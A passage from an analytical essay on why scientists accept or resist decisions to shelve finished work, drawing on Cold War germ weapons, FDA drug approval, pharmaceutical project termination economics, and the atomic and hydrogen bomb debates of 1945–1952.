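Scientists on each side thought they were responding to the other's weapons. Patrick says of the Cold War years that people at Detrick "felt very strongly" that the Soviets had a powerful programme. Alibek later recalled believing that the Americans were still secretly running their own programme, and changing his mind only after he toured the old American sites in December 1991. He resigned soon afterwards.

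A scientist who believes that the enemy is cheating has a respectable reason to see continued work as his professional duty, since stopping would leave his own country exposed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections through which he could find out that he was wrong. A Soviet biologist who heard that Fort Detrick had become a cancer laboratory could easily have taken this for a cover story, because his own employer used medicine as its cover.

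Inspections would have been difficult in any case. In a RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) observes that effective controls on technology tend to focus on physical assets. That works less well in biology, where a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant, even from inside. Governments did later try to negotiate inspections. Meselson, who attended one round as an American delegate, blames the drug industry's trade association, which assumed that its members would object to visits. After the United States withdrew from the talks, Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told him that the industry's factories had few secrets worth hiding and that he would have welcomed verification. This is one delegate's account of a long negotiation, and Vagelos could hardly speak for all the other executives.

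The Soviet case poses another problem for the view. There too the state held the decision, and it told Biopreparat's scientists to build. An authority that can forbid a weapon can generally also order one, so taking the decision away from the builders does not make it a good one.

Verification was not strictly necessary for the American ban on stockpiling germ weapons to last, either. Although the United States could not check what the Soviets were doing, its leaders kept the ban because they did not think they needed such weapons to deter anyone. Verification probably mattered more to the scientists, who were being asked to believe that their work had become unnecessary.

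### Drug approval

Drug regulation is the routine example of an outsider holding the decision. In one respect it is a clearer example than Fort Detrick, because the regulator does not employ the people who made the drug. A company that has spent ten years developing a medicine still cannot sell it in the United States until the FDA agrees that it is safe and effective enough for its intended use.

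A drug company knows in advance roughly what it has to show. Since 1962 American law has required evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, and companies usually meet the FDA before the large final trials to discuss what those trials should measure. If the FDA refuses approval, it sends a "complete response letter" describing the problems. The company can fix them and apply again, contest the ruling, or withdraw.

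The FDA often refuses a new drug at first and approves it later. In a 2014 *JAMA* paper, Leonard Sacks and colleagues examined 302 applications for new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved only half of them at the first attempt, but nearly three quarters by the end of the study. For drugs approved on a later attempt, the median delay was 435 days.

Until recently, outsiders rarely saw the FDA's letters refusing approval. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 of them, but all concerned products it later approved, which made refusal look more temporary than it is. In September it published 89 more, including some about products it had not approved. Some of the letters question whether a drug is safe or effective. Others concern manufacturing problems, such as a failed factory inspection, which a scientist can presumably accept more easily than a finding that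 her drug doesn't work.

The letters record the agency's reasons but contain little about how the applicants took them. There is some evidence that companies do not like repeating those reasons. In a 2015 study for the *BMJ*, FDA researchers compared 61 earlier letters with the companies' own announcements and found that the press releases included only about one in seven of the agency's statements about what was wrong. A company with shareholders to reassure would be expected to leave such statements out, whatever its scientists thought. Companies do obey the agency, but selling the drug anyway would be illegal, so their obedience does not show that they accept its decision.

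The FDA has interests too. Industry fees pay for much of its work on drugs, and its officials can expect more blame for approving a drug that kills people than for delaying one that would have saved lives. But a company pays the same application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and the reviewers don't get a share of the sales.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, builders will accept a refusal more readily when the person refusing has no stake in the work. The FDA comes fairly close to having no stake, and Nixon was further from it. An employer who would profit from deployment has a stake, and so does one who would save money by cancelling, because the builders can then suspect that the stated danger is an excuse.

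Scientists will probably also accept a decision not to deploy their work more readily if they knew the criteria before they started. A drug company whose product is rejected can still agree that the decision followed the rules. The scientists at Detrick had no such criteria. Their weapons had done well in trials, but the president objected to having the weapons at all, so no further result could have changed his mind.

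Giving the builders other work should also help, if it comes before they scatter. If so, the scientists at Pine Bluff should have taken the closure better than those at Detrick, who waited almost two years for a plan. Letters or interviews from Pine Bluff would be a good test of this, because both groups lost the same programme through the same decision.

Finally, the view predicts that builders will want to see that their rivals have stopped. A drug company already knows that no competitor can legally sell an unapproved drug in the same market. Where nobody can check, the view predicts that builders will comply as long as someone makes them, and will start arguing for a restart once they suspect a rival never stopped.

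## The view that pay, credit and careers decide

Shelving finished work can affect the pay, reputation and next job of the scientists who built it, whoever makes the decision. On this view, those effects largely determine whether they accept it. Scientists tolerate shelving when it does them little harm, and resist it when their income or standing depends on someone using the work.

The view's main strength is that it can explain why similar people behave differently. Two cancer biologists may have the same training and professional duties and answer to the same regulator, yet one drops a doubtful drug and the other keeps it going. The difference may be that the first has three other drugs to work on and the second has none. The view also fits Paul Berg, who gave up one risky experiment but kept the research he cared about most, and Bill Patrick, who still had defensive work to do once the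 germ weapons were gone.

Scientists seldom admit that money or status decided whether they accepted that their work might never be deployed, so how they respond to job offers and failing projects is better evidence.

### What publishing is worth to a scientist

Economists have tried to put a price on one thing scientists lose when an employer shelves their work, the chance to publish it. Comparing salaries in jobs that allow publishing with salaries in jobs that don't can give the wrong answer when the scientists differ in ability. Suppose an outstanding biologist is offered $110,000 by a firm that keeps its results secret and $90,000 by one that would let her publish, while an average biologist is offered $75,000 and $60,000 for the same two kinds of job. If she takes the open job and he takes the secret one, a salary survey will show the open job paying $15,000 more, although both were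 offered less for the job that allowed publishing.

The economist Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the several job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received before accepting one. This held each person's ability constant, at least as employers saw it. Jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even when Stern left out universities, but the result depended heavily on comparing offers to the same person. The discount usually quoted from the study is about a quarter. According to *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016), the pay gap between universities and industry shrinks from 28% to 13% after allowing for the different kinds of people who choose each.

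If Stern's estimate carried over to another field, an employer could calculate how much more it would have to pay researchers to accept secrecy. For example, a company might have 50 researchers who earn $200,000 each and are free to publish. If they accept a quarter less pay for that freedom, they could earn about $267,000 each somewhere that kept their results secret. To impose secrecy without making them worse off, the company would have to pay each of them about $67,000 more a year, or about $3.3 million in all. A company with a valuable product could easily afford that.

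Later work replaced Stern's single price with a wide range. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015) reports that the median scientist in the survey, choosing among hypothetical job offers, wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing. An 18% raise would cost the imaginary company $1.8 million a year but satisfy only about half of its researchers, if they resembled the people in the survey.

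The company could save the money by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but scientists who thought themselves more able, and those from top institutions, put a higher price on it. 9to5Mac (2015) reported complaints from academics that Apple's secrecy was keeping the best AI researchers away. "The really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment," said Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's pioneers. A year later Apple began to let its AI researchers publish, and SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that the aim was to attract and keep talent.

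Scientists also publish for different reasons, which affects what an employer could offer them instead. In an earlier paper, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach suggest that patents may increasingly replace publications for scientists who want recognition from their peers. A patent is a poor substitute for a publication if a scientist wants the whole field to have the result. Scientists who accept lower pay now because publications lead to better jobs may later ask for more money, or leave.

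All these studies estimate how much money would make up for having to keep work secret, which is only part of the loss when finished work goes unused. A biologist at a secretive drug company can still see her drug reach patients. If the company shelves the drug, she loses that too, and perhaps any credit for it, unless someone gives it privately or years later. The PhD candidates also answered before starting work, and someone who has spent ten years on a project may want much more than 18%.

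### Firms with only one drug

Drug companies offer a harder test because they often end projects. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests whether the drug works and at what dose, and Phase III tests it in a much larger group. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites an analysis of 9,704 projects between 2011 and 2020. In that analysis, 52% of drugs passed Phase I, 29% of those passed Phase II, 58% of the remainder passed Phase III, and regulators approved 91% of the rest. Together, these rates imply that about 8% of drugs entering Phase I are eventually approved.

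A drug in trials is less finished than a tested weapon, because the compound exists but nobody yet knows whether it works. But people have already worked on it for years, and someone has to decide whether to continue.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared how two kinds of company made that decision. The sample was 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. The large companies had drugs on the market and usually many more in development. The small ones had revenues of $30 million or less, no drugs on the market, and typically one or two in trials. Guedj and Scharfstein also divided the small companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

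| Company | Drugs entering Phase I | Went on to Phase II within two years | Of those, went on to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 139 | 45.3% | 34.9% |
| Small, with little cash | 55 | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Small, with plenty of cash | 41 | 75.6% | 3.2% |

The last figure is one drug out of 31. The small companies with money pushed three quarters of their drugs into Phase II, where nearly all of them stalled. Tumours shrank in about 4% of patients in these companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12% at the large companies.

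Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that Phase II succeeds, *X* the value of the drug if it does, *I* the cost of the trial, and *A* what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. The shareholders should want to continue only if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. But the managers also get a private benefit *b* from the project, such as a job that suits their particular knowledge, so they will continue if *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*.

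Suppose the drug has a one in five chance of success, would be worth $200 million if it succeeds, needs a $30 million trial and could be sold today for $15 million. Continuing is worth $10 million on average, so the company should stop. If the managers value keeping the project at $8 million, continuing is worth $18 million to them, and they will run the trial. A company with little cash has to persuade outside investors to fund such a trial, which would explain why the poorer small companies behaved more like the large ones.

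Guedj and Scharfstein checked whether small companies had instead accepted longer odds for the chance of bigger payoffs, but neither the size of a drug's market nor its novelty accounted for the difference. The drugs that small companies did get to market also sold less, at $12.7 million in the first year against $99.7 million for large companies. (That comparison includes only seven drugs from small companies, and a company without a sales force would probably sell less of anything.) Inexperience is a better alternative explanation, and other economists have favoured it, but it doesn't easily explain why companies with cash had a much lower success rate in Phase II than those without.

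A more serious difficulty is that the large companies differed in two ways. Their scientists had other drugs to work on, and senior managers with no particular attachment to any one drug made the decision. The result therefore gives about as much support to the view that someone else should decide as to the view that careers decide. To separate the two, one would want a company where scientists had safe jobs and still decided whether to continue their own projects.

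### Reading the evidence

Guedj and Scharfstein also allow that *b* could stand for plain over-optimism, which is hard to distinguish from self-interest when the evidence is unclear. They point out that a trial rarely just succeeds or fails, and that reasonable people can disagree about the results. Suppose tumours shrink in 6% of patients. A founder whose company will close without the drug may honestly find this promising, because the patients were very ill and two of them did remarkably well, while a manager with four other drugs may just as honestly think the drug is weak.

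If this view is right, pay should distort decisions most where the project team knows more than its bosses and the evidence is open to interpretation. Da Rin and colleagues found roughly that pattern. They studied bonuses for meeting research goals, which companies often measured by the number of drugs that moved to the next phase. The share of companies in their sample with such bonuses rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. In Phase II, where they argue that teams have the most private information, the bonuses lowered the success rate of drugs developed in-house compared with drugs licensed from other firms. In Phases I and III, the bonuses had no effect or a positive one.

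Licensed drugs are a useful comparison because a company examines a drug closely before paying for it, which makes it less likely to take on a weak one. Companies adopted the bonuses partly because their research was becoming less productive, and those in the most trouble may have been the most eager. Da Rin and colleagues control for differences between companies, but this existing trouble could still explain some of the damage. It would not explain well why the damage appeared only in Phase II.

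Money is only part of the explanation. In a 1976 experiment, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund, and it then did badly. Others were told that a predecessor had made that choice. When both groups had more money to hand out, the students who had made the first choice themselves gave the failing part more. They had no salary or career at stake in the imaginary company, but they seem to have wanted their first decision to have been right. A defender of the view can count that as a kind of reputation, but if every motive counts as pay, credit or career, the view is compatible with any result.

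### Paying people to stop

Drug companies have long known about this problem. *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (*Pharmaceutical Executive*, 2004) quoted Gary Cupit, a vice-president at Novartis, as admitting that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". The magazine put the cost of a drug in trials at about $30,000 a day, so the extra year would cost about $11 million.

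Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, argue that the real obstacles to stopping early are behavioural, cultural and organisational rather than technical. A team that keeps a weak drug in development loses little when the drug fails, because everyone knows that most do, and the team's members "may be praised for their perseverance". They propose that companies reward good decisions instead of good outcomes, count ending a drug that would never have sold as a success, and either drop targets for moving projects forward or tie them to quality. They also recommend that staff learn how their early decisions turned out, which often doesn't happen because projects take over a decade.

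The British-Swedish company AstraZeneca tried something like this. Between 2005 and 2010 it got more drugs into late trials than its competitors, but more of them failed there. From 2011 it judged projects by whether they had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial prospects. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes this framework, which came from a review of the company's earlier projects. The company also encouraged teams to practise what it called "truth seeking", which meant trying to find out whether a drug worked instead of trying to keep it in development. The proportion of drugs that got from selection for development to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

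That is a large improvement, but the company changed so many things at once that the effect of its new attitude to stopping projects is unknown. Its own employees also produced the figures. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) pointed out that the figures covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, where success should be easier, and a company can raise its success rate by choosing less ambitious projects.

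Rewarding people for stopping projects could bias them the other way, since someone whose bonus depends on spotting failures will presumably see more of them than there are. The forum user ipsvirus (2015), in *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, a thread about the paper by Peck and colleagues, reposted a Chinese commentary arguing that failures are hard to recognise. The first statin did nothing in its first animal test, Prozac failed its first Phase II trial, and the first drug of its kind for reducing stomach acid to enter human trials was too toxic. A company that was quick to stop might have lost all three types of medicine.

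None of this directly shows whether the scientists accepted the decisions. AstraZeneca's success rate would have risen just as much if managers had ended weak projects over scientists' furious objections. Novartis' *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects* describes a team that "successfully terminated" a project after an inhaled drug inflamed the lungs of animals, which suggests that the company wants staff to be able to take some pride in stopping. But this is a company's advice to its staff, so it is weak evidence of how they actually behave.

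### When the product works too well

A failed drug is an odd model for a working product that someone judges too dangerous to use. Their training prepares scientists to end a failing drug and admit that the idea was wrong, but leaving a working product unused means giving it up even though they were right. Rivals are also unlikely to profit from picking up a failed drug.

Some abandoned drugs fall in between. One of the reviews that Da Rin and colleagues cite, covering 30 companies between 2013 and 2018, found that a fifth of terminations were unrelated to safety or efficacy and happened because the company had changed its strategy, run short of money or lost hope of good sales. Another review found that four large companies had dropped 21% of their Phase I and II drugs while trimming their portfolios. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects between 1980 and 1994,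 treats expected profit as part of the decision to start human trials. Drug scientists therefore regularly lose projects that might have worked. But a company that drops a drug for these reasons expects to be better off, whereas a company that withholds a valuable product gives up income.

Licensing contracts suggest that builders may be less willing to accept this kind of shelving. Da Rin and colleagues found that the contracts limit a large company's ability to drop a licensed drug for strategic reasons unrelated to the drug itself. Economists usually explain these limits as a way for the large company to commit itself to a risky project. A small firm that expects further payments as its drug advances would also have reason to want protection against a partner that might shelve it.

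The finding about companies with one drug should still hold when the product works, because a private benefit affects the decision either way. In the earlier example, leaving the finished product unused made sense once the expected harm exceeded its benefit of 100. If the people who decide would lose 30 in pay and standing by leaving it unused, they will favour using it until the expected harm reaches 130. The unclear evidence is now about whether the product is dangerous rather than whether it works, and people have at least as much room to read it favourably. A failed trial eventually ends the argument about a drug, but a product that nobody uses can't cause the disaster that would settle whether it was dangerous.

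For the same reason, AstraZeneca's results don't apply here. Its success rate could rise because later trials showed which drugs had deserved to continue. If a company withholds a product it considers dangerous and nothing bad happens, the decision may have been wise or needless, and its staff will probably never find out which, so the advice to tell people how their decisions turned out doesn't help. The company could still reward staff for assessing the danger carefully, if it were willing to pay as much for the answer "don't use it" as for "use it".

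Offering the builders another good project should also help, because they would lose less by giving up the first. In the example, it might cut their private loss from 30 to 5. It would not change the benefit of 100, much of which may be income for the company. Staff who own shares would get part of that income wherever they worked next. Somebody else may also want to use the finished product, even if its builders have happily moved on.

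## The view that finished work gets used

On the view that finished work gets used, a device that works attracts people who want to use it, and its builders' moral doubts, supervisors and pay only affect how long that takes. By the time the atomic bomb worked, in July 1945, a committee in Washington had already agreed what sort of target it should destroy. Some of the scientists who had built it were still writing to ask whether anyone should use it at all, but on this view they were bound to be too late.

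J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the best-known statement of the idea in April 1954, at a government hearing on his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, a line that *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) uses as a heading for part of the testimony. He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He was explaining why he had advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and stopped opposing it in 1951. The board suspected his motives for opposing it, so he had a reason to present giving way to a good design as something any scientist would do.

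According to the argument from technical momentum, pressure to use a device builds well before it is finished. While the project may still fail, asking who should use the result seems premature, so the scientists put the question off until they have one. Meanwhile, officers have to train crews and choose targets, and officials have to justify the money, so they plan on the assumption that the device will work. Few people work on alternatives to using it. By the time the device works, there is a detailed plan to use it on a set date, but only a suggestion that it not be used. The builders have also lost most of their bargaining power, because nobody now depends on work they could slow down or abandon.

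The view that finished work gets used could mean only that finishing work makes it much more likely to be used. It could also mean that finished work is always used eventually, which is a much stronger claim.

### The bomb's builders, 1944–1945

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, left before the bomb was finished. He had worked on it because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalls that he asked to go home in late 1944, once it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. The laboratory's intelligence chief had a file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still told him not to discuss his reason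 for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) describes Rotblat as the only scientist to walk out of the project, but also reports that some of his papers contradict his account. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat made them sound, though no less noble. Leaving did him less harm than it might have, because James Chadwick, who led the British team, saw advantages for British physics in having him back in Liverpool. The colleagues Rotblat might have persuaded did not hear his motives for leaving.

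Before he left and long afterwards, Rotblat asked several of these colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. The scientists who gave this reason thought they should enter the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others meant to wait until Japan surrendered, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues had started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan.

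Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had done much of the early work on reactors and plutonium, began to argue sooner, but still later than the officials. On 31 May 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb, agreed that the best target would be a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. According to the National Security Archive, a memorandum of 6 June recorded that the attack should come without warning. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff about the committee on 2 June. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, this set off "a flurry of activity".

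Nine days later, seven of the staff replied with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. They expected other countries to catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *The Franck Report* argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that other countries would not trust the United States to propose such an agreement after a surprise attack on Japan. Its signatories wanted the United States to explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the Allied nations, so that it could say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If an agreement looked impossible, they thought it better to delay even the demonstration, since every month of secrecy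 would lengthen the American lead.

Franck and his colleagues also expected the objection that Congress and the public would want a return on the large sum spent on the bomb. They replied that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them, and that polls showed the public would disapprove of using gas even to shorten the war. They argued that the public could therefore accept a government preparing a weapon and holding it back for all but the worst emergencies. They would still have allowed the bomb's use on Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. This was a release condition of sorts, but nobody who controlled the bomb had agreed to it.

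James Franck, the Nobel-winning physicist who chaired the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Compton forwarded the report with a note expressing doubts about it. An assistant gave Stimson a summary of the report's arguments on 26 June, five days after the Interim Committee had confirmed its recommendation to use the bomb as soon as possible.

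In the meantime the committee had asked its scientific panel for advice. The panel's members, Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, were all leaders of the project. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that their colleagues were divided, and that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, but recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the work first. They also disclaimed any special competence in political and military questions, although they had just given their view on one.

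The panel's answer may have been right, since a demonstration could have failed or left Japan's leaders unmoved. But the historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, points out that the project put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and no technical effort into working out how one could end the war without bloodshed. The best evidence for momentum in this episode is that the panel was comparing a weapon that thousands of people had spent years on with an idea that nobody had been paid to develop.

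In July the chemist Farrington Daniels polled the Chicago scientists at Compton's request. Section chiefs showed five options to some members of their groups, who put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 150 votes.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
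| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

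(The memo dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, which was a Wednesday, so it is unclear whether people voted before or after the first test on the 16th.)

The poll is far better evidence of opinion than a petition because it also counted those who wanted the bomb used. But it covered only one site, and about a third of the eligible academic staff did not vote. Some 87% chose an option that eventually allowed full use, but only 15% wanted to go straight to it. The winning option, "a military demonstration in Japan", was vague. A voter could have taken it to mean an attack on an isolated naval base, while an official could take it to mean Hiroshima. Compton passed the result up the army's chain of command, but it changed nothing.

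Leo Szilard, who had urged secrecy on fission in 1939 and then helped to start the American project, tried to reach President Harry Truman directly. His first petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard then weakened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms for Japan's surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it, eleven more people than had signed the first.

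More people would probably have signed Szilard's petition if those at other sites had been free to. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how it spread quickly at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, until the military stopped it as a security risk. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller decided not to circulate it. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He wrote that he should quit if Szilard convinced him the moral objections were valid, but he was not convinced. He argued that agreements would not help, because "the more decisive a weapon is the more surely it will be used". He thought using the bomb in combat might even be for the best, since it could persuade people that another war would be fatal. In his view, the accident that the scientists had worked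 out the bomb gave them no right to a say in its use, but they should get the facts to the public as soon as secrecy allowed.

Decades later Teller told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition, and that he was ashamed of it. The letter reads more as if Teller had his own reasons. Teller also wrote in his memoirs that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the plan. Wellerstein finds this the most interesting of Teller's second thoughts.

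General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, and then an assistant in Stimson's office filed it as secret. Truman never saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for grounds to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945) records that on 4 July he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for information. Gest, a signer at Oak Ridge, writes in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard thought it was too late to dissuade the government but wanted the scientists' objections on record.

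Few of the objectors accepted the outcome as legitimate. *Scientists Horrified*, a newspaper report of September 1945, describes seventeen bomb scientists as horrified by the use of their discovery. Their spokesman, Samuel Allison, had helped direct the first test and had hoped that a demonstration would be enough. The scientists had complied anyway, because by then their work was finished and they could no longer withhold it.

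Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* that prestige, access and good arguments are not enough, and that to affect such decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". The word "reliably" may make the claim defensible, but it is too pessimistic as general advice. Matthew Meselson held no office when he helped to persuade Nixon to give up toxin weapons, which had existed for years and which no general was waiting to use at the time.

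### Stopping before there was anything to use

Four years after Hiroshima, some of the same scientists tried to stop a weapon before it was built. The Soviet test of August 1949 had led American officials to consider an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger fusion reaction. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisory committee whether to go ahead. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member.

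The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse making the Super a high priority. In the same report they asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general. They argued that the Super was different because its power had no upper limit. Once designers could start the fusion reaction, they could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen.

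The members disagreed over what sort of promise to make:

- Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment. They warned that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and wrote that it should never be produced. If the Soviets built one anyway, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.
- Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

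The six also wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon was feasible. They had evidently learned from 1945 to object before the test. The report added that nobody could properly explore the Super without building and firing one, so the decision whether to build it could not wait until the research was finished.

In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission's members told the president that the question "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. His main worry was that the Soviet Union would build the weapon first. A finished weapon cannot have pushed him into the decision, because none existed. According to Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, there was "really no clear technical program"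 at the time, and new calculations soon showed that the optimism of 1949 had little basis.

Later events fit the view better. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, and the opposition among the advisers largely collapsed. Oppenheimer testified that the new programme was so sweet technically that one could not argue about it. Fermi had already helped with calculations in 1950. Bethe had opposed the weapon and at first refused to join, but he took a leading part in the theoretical work before the first full test in November 1952. He said that the outbreak of the Korean War had changed his mind, and that he had at first hoped to prove the weapon impossible.

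The six had called the weapon a threat to the human race, and a better design did not address that objection. But they had reasons to reconsider besides the beauty of the idea. They had also argued that the weapon might not work at all and that the Soviets might take more than a decade to build one. A workable design weakened both arguments, since Soviet physicists could find whatever American physicists had found. By then the president had also made a lawful decision against their advice, and a government adviser could carry it out while still thinking it wrong.

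Oppenheimer got little credit for changing his position. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that at the 1954 hearing the board's lawyer got him to agree that the committee's majority had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right.

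### Weapons that stayed on the shelf

Livermore also provided one of the best counterexamples. In 1957 it began Project Pluto, which aimed to build a nuclear ramjet for an unmanned missile. Air would enter the engine at about three times the speed of sound, expand as a red-hot reactor heated it, and shoot out of the back. Because the missile burned no ordinary fuel, it could have circled for days before flying low over the Soviet Union and dropping hydrogen bombs. In May 1964 engineers successfully ran a full-scale reactor at full power for about five minutes on a test stand in Nevada, but the Pentagon cancelled the project within weeks.

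The engine was close to finished, but the missile never flew, and it is hard to attribute this to restraint. By then, ballistic missiles could reach Soviet cities in about half an hour, cost less and were almost impossible to intercept. Pluto's dangers also counted against it. The reactor had no shielding to protect people on the ground, its exhaust was radioactive, and nobody had found an acceptable place to test-fly it. But the Pentagon funded the work for seven years despite these problems, and it would probably have found somewhere to fly the missile if the ballistic missiles had failed. The idea also survived, and in 2018 Russia announced that it was developing its own nuclear-powered cruise missile.

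Nerve gas is a harder case for the momentum view. Germany made thousands of tons of tabun during the Second World War and loaded much of it into shells and bombs, but never used it in battle, even when it was losing. Moral scruples do not explain this restraint, given the German leadership's record, and the weapon was not obsolete, because the Allies had nothing like it. But Hitler's advisers apparently believed that the Allies did have it, and they knew that Germany was badly exposed to retaliation with older gases. The chemists' opinions do not seem to have affected the decision. A finished weapon can therefore go unused even in a desperate war if its owners expect retaliation.

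The neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb that kills mainly by radiation, was closer to a case of political refusal. President Ronald Reagan ordered its production in 1981, but strong opposition in Western Europe, where the army meant to use it, kept the warheads in the United States until the government scrapped them. Samuel Cohen, the physicist who conceived it, never accepted this and argued for the weapon for the rest of his life.

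### Since Nagasaki

The view explains 1945 well because the builders had almost no means of resisting. They had not agreed on a condition the bomb had to meet before anyone could use it, so each group invented its own in the last two months. They had no power to refuse, since the army owned the bomb and could silence anyone who left. They also had little time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes a strict timetable, because the bombs had to be ready before the war ended, and a workforce that at its peak was a thousandth of the American population. Anyone who asked for a delay in July 1945 had to justify the risk that more soldiers would die in the meantime.

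The pressure to use the bomb eased sooner than someone who believes in momentum would expect. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman forbade its use without his express authority, and Japan surrendered before the question came up again. In the Korean War, the United States used no atomic bombs, although it had hundreds to the Soviet Union's handful and one of its generals wanted to use them. Governments have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since Nagasaki.

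The political scientist John Mark Hansen gives the atomic scientists some of the credit for the fact that nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, because they created a model of responsible science. They did campaign hard after the war, but fear of retaliation would explain much of that record without them, and it is hard to find a crisis in which a scientist's argument was decisive. One can also say that nuclear weapons are in constant use, because their owners rely on them to frighten each other. This broader meaning of "use" preserves the view that finished work gets used, but the view then has very little bearing on 1945, when the scientists were objecting to the destruction of a city.

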